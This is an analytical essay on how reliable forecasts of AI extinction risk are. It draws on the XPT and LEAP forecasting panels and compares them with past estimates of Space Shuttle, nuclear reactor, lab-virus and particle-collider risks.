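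The XPT did not run this comparison on its experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still matter. In log-odds, the public's median fell by 13.6, while the experts' and superforecasters' medians for AI are 2.1 apart. If the change of wording moved the experts' median a sixth as far as the public's, it would fall below the superforecasters' median.

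The spread of individual answers is another reason for caution. Among superforecasters who gave a number above zero, the highest estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. The median does not show this spread, and it would stay the same if everyone in the bottom quarter divided their answer by a thousand.

### Attempts to find a better method

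Morris (2023), writing with the institute in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, says that people usually treat a tiny chance as zero but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. Asking people for a small probability may therefore change their estimate.

The institute planned to check whether good forecasters contradict themselves about very small probabilities. It also planned to have them forecast events in simulated worlds, where researchers can work out the right answer, and to try asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as lightning. A simulation could show whether someone can tell one in a thousand from one in a million when the rules are known, but not whether they know the rules governing advanced AI.

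One commenter on the plan proposed that forecasters choose an order of magnitude first and then narrow it down. Another worried about what people imagine when they read "extinction". At the XPT's threshold of 5,000 survivors, about 99.99994% of humanity has died. A disaster that kills 99.99% leaves some 800,000 people alive, so a forecaster who pictures one is answering a question about a much more likely event.

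A year later, in an interview published as *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the XPT's numbers might be too high or too low. In late 2025, one of the institute's researchers said that its newer expert panel was including tests of framing and that the results would follow.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

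Since nobody can pay forecasters for being right about 2100, Karger and colleagues recommended paying them for something that organisers can check now. Their method, reciprocal scoring, works like this in its basic form:

1. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups, A and B.
2. Each member of A predicts the median forecast of B, and each member of B predicts the median of A.
3. The organisers compare each prediction with the other group's actual median.
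4. They pay the most to the people who came closest.

Suppose you are in group A and your careful estimate of a risk is 2%. If you know only that the people in group B are skilled and trying hard, your best guess about their median is also 2%. Careless work would cost you money, because group B probably wouldn't make the same mistakes. The members of B are in the same position, so both groups have a reason to estimate the risk accurately.

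According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the argument assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the true probability, and that forecasters have no better way to predict the other group's forecasts. They accept that the method produced forecasts as good as those from traditional scoring in some practical settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, where effort helps because there are data to study. They doubt that effort helps much in predicting human extinction from AI.

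The second assumption fails if you know what the other group tends to believe. Suppose your own estimate is 5%, but you have read that superforecasters usually say about 0.4%. You will earn more by predicting 0.4%, whether the true risk is 5% or one in a million. The published XPT medians could become a focal point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. Later panels might then agree more closely without learning anything about AI.

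In the XPT, participants who were better at predicting other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites this as one reason to trust the superforecasters' estimates over the experts'. The inference is reasonable if people who are better at predicting others' views are also better at judging the risk.

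But the same pattern could appear if low estimates were more common. People tend to assume others think as they do, so those closest to the median will predict it best. Someone at 30% who makes this assumption will miss a low median badly, even if 30% is correct. The institute said it was still testing whether accuracy about other people's views could serve as an early indicator. Until that accuracy has predicted accuracy about distant events, the link is weak evidence about who is right.

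### What a panel's number refers to

Questions about other people's answers are also easy to misread. In November 2025, the institute published results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts and other forecasters. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match. On average, experts predicted that 23% of panellists would choose rapid progress. The institute initially presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

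Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not the probability of a scenario. One expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of panellists to call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panellist calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that none do. Both could answer 23%, although they expect very different futures. The institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

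Estimates of extinction risk also depend on a less obvious assumption about how much people will do to prevent disaster, an ambiguity that a reader raised in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Forecasters can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Two people might agree about how dangerous AI would be if nobody tried to make it safe, yet give 3% and 0.3% because they expect different amounts of preventive effort. Morris suggests asking how likely an outcome is under each of several policies, which would make that assumption explicit.

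### The argument against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster can supply those reasons in only three ways.

A forecaster can estimate a probability by induction, from the base rate of similar past events. Insurers do this for car accidents, where the choice of past data might change an estimate by perhaps 20%. Political events are harder to estimate this way, but a country's exit from a currency union still resembles other broken agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor think that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

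A small probability can also be deduced from a trusted theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often huge ones occur. Researchers can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of AI development and the politics around it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power an AI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but we can't infer from that whether people would control it.

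The remaining option is subjective judgment, backed by the forecaster's record. The authors object to this because of the problems described above: the record concerns different events, it contains too few rare ones, and the outcome is too far away. They add that the reasons forecasters wrote in the XPT were mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They argue that scoring rules also push estimates up, because a forecaster who is unsure of a small probability has an incentive to report the higher end of the range.

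The logarithmic scoring rule does not inflate your estimate when you are unsure how small a probability is. Suppose you think the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Your expected score is highest if you report the average, 0.505%, which is about half the higher figure and about fifty times the lower one. That average is also the credence you should have under the rules of probability.

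The paper leaves aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the grounds that people who want restrictive policies carry the burden of proof. This may be a sound rule for legislators, but an expert deciding what to believe can't use it, because correcting only for errors in one direction biases the estimate.

### Deciding without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events. They want governments to adopt policies that would help whether the risk is negligible or larger. A reader replied that the same uncertainty about the risk should make them less confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, and that a policy should also make sense if the risk is high.

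An official who refuses to estimate the risk still has to permit, delay or forbid something. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the measure is worth buying if that chance is above 0.02%. An official who rejects it after making this comparison is implicitly treating the chance as lower than that. Karger makes a similar point in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, saying that decision-makers already rely on implicit forecasts and that stating them lets others see where they disagree.

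This reply justifies asking for numbers, but it doesn't show that any particular number is reliable. An official could compare the risk with a threshold without claiming to know the risk precisely, and could ask what reasons there are for placing it above or below. Karger accepts that policymakers find it harder to rely on a "black box number" from strangers than on analysts who explain the mechanisms behind a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters to publish their methods and evidence with their estimates.

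## Estimates of rare accidents outside AI, and what happened

Engineers and scientists have estimated the chances of other kinds of disasters before any had occurred. For spacecraft and nuclear reactors, we can now compare those estimates with what happened. We can't yet do this for laboratory-made viruses and particle colliders, but the published calculations show which assumptions produce a very small probability.

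### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1,000, compared with a factor of about 170 between the two sides of the 2023 collaboration on AI.

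Several of the estimates came from safety reviews for Galileo, a plutonium-powered probe that NASA planned to launch from a Shuttle. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), contractors at J. H. Wiggins found that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically in 1 in 59 to 1 in 34 launches. The committee overseeing their work considered that record out of date and assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each of the Shuttle's two boosters. It then added a second figure of 1 in 10,000, citing improvements in design and manufacture. Another group of contractors, working for the Air Force in 1983, objected that nobody had justified these numbers quantitatively. They reanalysed the launch record and put the boosters' failure rate at about 1 in 100.

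NASA's Johnson Space Center produced its own analysis in 1985, in which staff rated the likelihood of each possible failure listed on a set of worksheets. They rated a fracture in a booster's casing or joints as "remote", which a separate table defined as 1 in 100,000. A failure close to this one destroyed Challenger. Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, defended the same probability before Congress. He described it as both the actual risk and the design objective, but a design objective is not evidence of the actual risk.

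The engineers' figure was much closer to the historical record. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. That count included early flights that exposed design errors, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, which was a reasonable basis for expecting fewer failures on the Shuttle but gave no way to estimate how many fewer.

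Engineers also disagreed among themselves about how likely the Shuttle's main engines were to fail. Those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent engineer advising NASA estimated 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman based his own rough estimate on the engines' record. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half, so he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. At 500 seconds per flight, that is a 1 in 500 chance per engine on each flight, not counting known faults that nobody had fixed.

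NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight had been right, and 39% if the risk had been 1 in 100.

The engineers' figure was probably still too low for the early flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at different points in the programme. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, give the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. A risk that high is compatible with the flight record, in which the first loss was Challenger, on the 25th flight. At 1 in 12 per flight, there was a 37% chance of losing at most one Shuttle in the first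 25.

Hamlin found that the risk barely improved over those 25 flights and fell mainly after the accidents, when engineers knew what to fix. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, but that the risk later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more debris began hitting the Shuttle. These retrospective figures are estimates too, and hindsight may have made the two causes of loss look more likely than they were.

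Benjamin and colleagues also estimated what a careful analyst could have found before Challenger. When they removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents, the remaining causes made up only about a fifth of the risk. NASA already knew that the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, could fail in the cold, and that foam could damage the Shuttle. It underestimated both dangers, largely because earlier flights had succeeded.

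Feynman describes how this happened with the O-rings. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. The 24 earlier flights without a loss were also weak evidence about the overall risk, because they favour a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight over 1 in 100 by less than 1.3 to 1.

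Someone who knew nothing about the Shuttle could have started with the failure rate of other new rockets. In Benjamin and colleagues' survey of launch systems introduced between 1957 and 1999, 28% of the systems' first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. A rocket that fails to reach orbit does not necessarily kill anyone, so these rates overstate the risk of losing a crew. But even the lower rate is several thousand times the managers' estimate.

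### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400 and led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated the chance that a reactor core would melt at about 1 in 20,000 per year. American commercial reactors of the kind it studied had run for some 200 reactor-years without a meltdown (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). With 95% confidence, that record could rule out only rates above about 1 in 67 per year, so the study had to rely on a model to support its much lower estimate.

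The team combined event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Data on pumps, valves and operators then give a probability for an accident that nobody has seen.

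Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reactor pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and each of two emergency pumps has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail 1 time in 10,000, and the core will melt once in ten million years. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fire or a maintenance error disables both pumps together, the core will melt about once in 900,000 years, or eleven times as often. Engineers call such a shared failure a common-cause failure, and an analyst who leaves it out can calculate a probability that is far too low, even with accurate data on every part.

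Rasmussen's team allowed that its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction. That would put the probability of a core melt between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000. The team admitted it could not prove that it had included every possible accident, but thought it was unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had dealt poorly with common-cause failures, which would make the figure too low, but it had also chosen cautious values for many uncertain quantities and given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which would have the opposite effect. The reviewers were sure only that the team had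 greatly understated its uncertainty, because its data were thin and some of its statistical methods were wrong.

People closer to the industry thought the estimate was too pessimistic. The research contractor Science Applications argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, and that if it was too low, it was off by less than a factor of four. But it agreed that the error range was too narrow.

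In January 1979 the commission announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable (Lewis, 1979). That March, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Two years later, *WASH-1400* (1981), a comparison of the study with operating experience, still concluded that the study's core-melt probability could not be an underestimate.

Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had operated for 15,080 reactor-years. The observed accident rate over that period depends on which accidents are included.

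| What counts as a core-melt accident | Number | Rate per reactor-year | Compared with 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three reactors that melted at Fukushima, plus the other two | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 6.6 times |
| Fukushima as one accident, plus the other two | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times |
| Fukushima as one accident and Three Mile Island | 2 | about 1 in 7,500 | 2.7 times |
| Only accidents from causes that analysts had modelled | 1 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times |

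Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima once because one event, the earthquake and tsunami, caused all three meltdowns. That makes sense for measuring how often accidents start, but Rasmussen estimated the chance of a meltdown per reactor, which favours counting all three. One reason to exclude Chernobyl is that its design was unlike that of the American reactors in the study.

The last row is the least fair test. Benjamin and colleagues attribute Three Mile Island mainly to poor diagnostic equipment in the control room, a factor the study had left out, and Chernobyl to operators' actions that risk analyses of the time did not cover. Rasmussen's estimate looks accurate if both accidents are excluded, but he had said that his team was unlikely to have missed anything important.

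The observed rate falls just within the study's factor of five if Fukushima counts as one accident, but outside it if Fukushima counts as three. At a true rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, there was a 4% probability of three or more accidents in 15,080 reactor-years, so the estimate was probably too low, though chance could have played a part. If the true rate had been 12 times lower than that, the probability would have been 1 in 25,000.

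The study was more useful for ranking the dangers. It identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that regulators were not giving these enough attention. At Three Mile Island, coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling.

### Laboratory-made viruses

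In 2014 and 2015, specialists published estimates of the risk from experiments that make influenza viruses more transmissible. The virologist Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that a lab worker might catch such a virus and start a pandemic.

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated the yearly chance that an infection in a laboratory leads to widespread transmission. They multiplied two probabilities. The first was the chance that somebody in a laboratory becomes infected in a given year. American high-containment laboratories had recorded four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per year. The second was the chance that one infection leads to widespread transmission,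 which they took from models of influenza outbreaks and put at 5% to 60%. The result was between 1 in 10,000 and roughly 1 in 1,000 per laboratory-year.

Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that an average for other laboratories did not apply to his. His staff worked under stricter containment, and vaccination, antiviral drugs and quarantine would make it harder for an infection to spread. He concluded that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. That rate is more than three million times lower than the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

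Both sides started from recorded laboratory infections, so most of the gap between their estimates comes from how much they think the precautions reduce the risk. Six precautions that each reduce the risk tenfold will together reduce it a millionfold if they fail independently. But they can fail together, like the pumps in the reactor example. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure will not take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine. In 2014 an influenza laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally contaminated a sample of a milder bird flu with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. Strict precautions at the second laboratory would have protected people there only if the laboratory also used them for the milder virus.

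The historical average has the opposite weakness, because it does not account for a very careful laboratory's precautions. Fouchier knew his own precautions better than his critics did, but he also wanted the research to continue.

No outcome has settled the argument. Even if Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is right, a hundred laboratory-years of this work would have a 90% to 99% chance of passing without a pandemic. A period without a pandemic would therefore be as weak a test of these estimates as a period without a catastrophe is of estimates of AI extinction.

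### Particle colliders and flawed arguments

Physicists have published some of the smallest estimates. Before a collider at Brookhaven, New York, began smashing gold nuclei together in 2000, some people worried that it might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that could destroy the Earth by converting ordinary matter into more strangelets. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz pointed out that heavy nuclei also collide naturally in space. If those collisions made dangerous strangelets, stars would sweep them up and explode, and astronomers would see more supernovae than they do. The three physicists concluded that the chance of a catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million.

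*Probing the Improbable* (2010), by the philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg, examines what such a number means. A calculation gives the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Anyone deciding whether to run the collider needs the overall chance of disaster, which includes the possibility that the argument is wrong.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so

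P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose a sound argument would put the risk at one in a billion, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed. Suppose also that, without the argument, you would put the risk at one in a thousand. Then

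P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Reducing the calculated figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total, but a second, independent safety argument might lower it.

Expert physicists sometimes make serious mistakes. In 1954, the American hydrogen bomb Castle Bravo exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. Ord and his co-authors use the rate at which journals retract papers to help estimate how often scientific arguments are flawed. That rate misses unnoticed flaws, and it includes papers that got less scrutiny than a collider's safety report.

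A tiny estimate can still be useful under this formula. Much depends on P(X|not A), the risk you would estimate if the argument failed. A flaw in a proof that a collider is safe is not a reason to think the collider is dangerous. Suppose the proof puts the risk at one in a billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If you would put the risk at one in a million were the proof flawed, the overall risk only doubles, to about two in a billion. Physicists have other reasons to doubt that dangerous strangelets could form, so they may think even one in a million is too high. Someone who distrusts all the relevant physics will choose a much larger number.

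Colliders have since run for years without causing a catastrophe. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised similar fears about microscopic black holes, but experiments there have found no sign of them since high-energy collisions began in 2010. This record is very weak evidence about whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion, because years of safe operation would be very likely in either case.

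The same formula applies to the Shuttle. Suppose an outsider in 1985 gave the managers a 90% chance of being right about 1 in 100,000, and otherwise would have used Feynman's 1 in 50 for mature rockets. The outsider's estimate would have been about 1 in 500, two hundred times the managers' figure. For Fouchier's calculation, a 1% chance of a serious flaw, with the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range as the fallback, gives about one in a million per year. That is about 33,000 times Fouchier's figure, but a hundred times below the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. How to mix rival estimates is a larger question, but these examples show why extremely small estimates need so much support.

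### A warning that proved too high

Allowing for the possibility that an argument is flawed moves its estimate towards what you would believe without the argument. This usually raises a very small probability, because it has so little room to fall, but it can lower an alarmingly high one.

In the 1960s, NASA hired General Electric to calculate the chance of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely. Haggai Cohen, NASA's deputy chief engineer at the time, told IEEE Spectrum that the answer was less than 5%. NASA's administrator feared that publishing the numbers would do irreparable harm, and ended the work. Between 1969 and 1972, six of seven attempted landings succeeded and all seven crews came home. If each mission had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least six successes would have been about one in ten million.

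Cohen was recalling the study about two decades later. The study may have assessed an early design that engineers later improved, so the final spacecraft could have been much safer than the one General Electric analysed. But it was far too pessimistic as a forecast of whether Apollo would work.

The failed warning also affected the Shuttle. According to Cohen, NASA deliberately avoided numerical risk assessment afterwards and relied on careful design instead. Many Apollo engineers went on to build the Shuttle. Because NASA distrusted the calculations, it did not collect much of the data they required, and by the 1980s it could say that it lacked the data to make them. Trusting its designers had worked for Apollo, but it made managers overconfident about the Shuttle.

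Insiders have therefore erred in both directions, and their job titles did not reliably indicate who was right. Rocketdyne's engineers were far more optimistic about their engines than Marshall's were, and General Electric's formal analysis was further from the outcome than NASA's informal confidence. The best Shuttle estimates started from how often similar machines had failed and adjusted that rate only modestly. Rasmussen's team had much less history to work from, but its detailed model came within a factor of about seven on the least favorable count in the table.

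These cases are a biased sample. Inquiries follow disasters, so underestimates of risk are easier to find than overestimates. The cases can't establish that experts usually understate rare risks, or by how much.

The people who made these estimates also differ from those who estimate AI risk. Some people study AI's dangers because they were already worried about AI, whereas the Shuttle's engineers did not join NASA out of worry about rockets.

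## Whether forecasting skill carries over to long-run risk

The main reason to trust superforecasters' low estimates of the risk from AI is that they have forecasting records outsiders can compare, unlike NASA's managers and engineers or the scientists who argued about bird flu. The argument is that superforecasters have been more accurate than other people on questions that resolve within about a year, so they are probably more accurate about extinction by 2100 too. This favours their 0.38% over the AI experts' 3% only if they forecast better than specialists, not just other volunteers. Their advantage also has to last for 78 years and extend to an unprecedented event.

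### The record on short questions

Tetlock's early work gives more reason to distrust specialists than to trust anyone else. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Over about two decades they gave more than 80,000 probabilities, usually by dividing 100% among three outcomes, such as more of something, less of it or no change. On average they would have scored better by giving each outcome an equal probability. They were no more accurate within their own specialities than outside them, and they did worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. The least accurate were people with one big theory who made long-range forecasts about their own subject. This might describe some of the people who warn about AI, but Tetlock did not find another group that was good at long-range forecasting. He later wrote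 that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance as their forecasts approached five years ahead.

The Good Judgment Project then found people who did much better on shorter-term questions. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, began a four-year contest in forecasting political and economic events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers recruited about 5,000 volunteers online, according to *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022). They named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them into teams. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), their team easily beat a field of more than 25,000 forecasters.

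The superforecasters' advantage over other volunteers was large. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a score of 0.146 for their combined forecasts and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters, where lower is better. In a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. But when the XPT's participants made their forecasts, the year 2100 was about 95 times further off than 300 days.

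None of these figures compares superforecasters with specialists. People usually base that comparison on a claim by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. According to Longterm Wiki, the company claims its forecasts were over 30% more accurate than those of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research firm Arb disputed the usual interpretation of this figure in a 2022 review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. The analysts traded on an internal prediction market, apparently in low volumes, while the project used its best algorithm for weighting and combining individual forecasts. When the project's forecasters also traded on a market, they did about as well as the analysts. Much of the 30% may therefore come from a better way of combining forecasts, and the figure doesn't measure how a single superforecaster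 compares with a single analyst.

### How the XPT forecasts turned out

The XPT allows a fairer comparison, because superforecasters and specialists answered the same questions under the same rules. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, on subjects such as AI, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's September 2025 analysis, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical scores. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, and their typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

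Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. It may have slightly beaten the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm. Two decades earlier, Tetlock's experts were also less accurate than the same kind of algorithm.

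The simple algorithms did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule would also give human extinction a probability of zero, but its good score on these questions is hardly evidence that zero is correct. The same caution applies to superforecasters' low probabilities for rare events.

The groups differed more on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, respectively.

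| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

These four events are closely related, because language models improved faster than people expected and raised the scores on all four. If the events were independent, the ratios would multiply, and the results would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. If the events are counted as one surprise, the results favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. The experts were also far from right, giving these outcomes less than a one in four chance on average.

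Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technologies that progressed more slowly than either group expected. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts predicted faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which happened to make them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their predictions could reflect enthusiasm for their own fields as much as knowledge. Using these scores to judge the two groups' extinction estimates therefore requires deciding whether AI in this century will develop more like language models did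 after 2022 or more like green hydrogen.

The institute also compared people's accuracy on the short-run questions with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result undermines the simplest argument for trusting the panel. If skill on short-run questions also made people more accurate about 2100, the best forecasters should have clustered around some estimate, high or low. A modest connection could still exist, because thirty-eight questions, several of them closely related, are a noisy measure of skill, and noise weakens any observed correlation. But the result also gives an expert who puts the risk at 10% no reason to dismiss the panel, since the accurate forecasters were no more likely to give high estimates than low ones.

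### What the 2026 panel changed

Superforecasters have revised their views of AI since the XPT. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters in its LEAP survey when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as AI on sale that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

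Superforecasters also expected faster progress on a nearer milestone. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete by how long the tasks would take a human expert. The median superforecaster expected a model to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

A survey asked experts and superforecasters how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 people who took part in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the difference between the two groups.

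On these measures, superforecasters therefore no longer expect less of AI than experts do. Some of the convergence could come from the choice of experts. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and industry leaders, so they may be more cautious than the AI specialists in the XPT. But the superforecasters who answered twice raised their estimates by more than the experts did, which the choice of experts would not explain.

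Experts have also underestimated AI progress, so agreeing with them doesn't guarantee accuracy. In a late 2025 LEAP survey, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that 33% meant solving five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved three between them, so a few problems made a large difference to the percentage. Even so, the experts had expected that score to take five years. Where experts and superforecasters disagreed in that survey, the experts usually expected more progress.

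The superforecasters also revised their views after AI progress had exceeded their 2022 forecasts. Their willingness to revise is a good sign about their current estimates, but it doesn't make up for failing to predict the change. A forecaster who updates on an extinction risk only after the evidence is obvious may do so too late to be useful.

### Capabilities and harm

An estimate of extinction from AI combines a judgment about how capable AI will become with a judgment about how much harm those capabilities would do. If AI short of AGI poses almost no extinction risk, then

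P(extinction) ≈ P(AGI) × P(extinction | AGI).

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by a given date at 25%, and the chance of extinction given AGI at 1%. Their estimate of extinction is then 0.25%. If they became certain of AGI, it would rise to 1%, and news about timing could not raise it further. The superforecasters' answers to the survey question about AGI were similar. Their median estimate was 0.225%, and it rose only to 1% when they assumed AGI. Their low expectations for AI progress could therefore have lowered their estimate by a factor of four to five. To conclude that they were wrong by more than that, we need evidence that they misjudged how likely AGI is to cause extinction.

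Exam scores, Olympiad medals and AGI dates don't show whether forecasting skill carries over to long-run risk. The 2026 panel's results suggest that superforecasters and experts can agree on capabilities and still differ about consequences. Superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than experts did, but 69.8% of them thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

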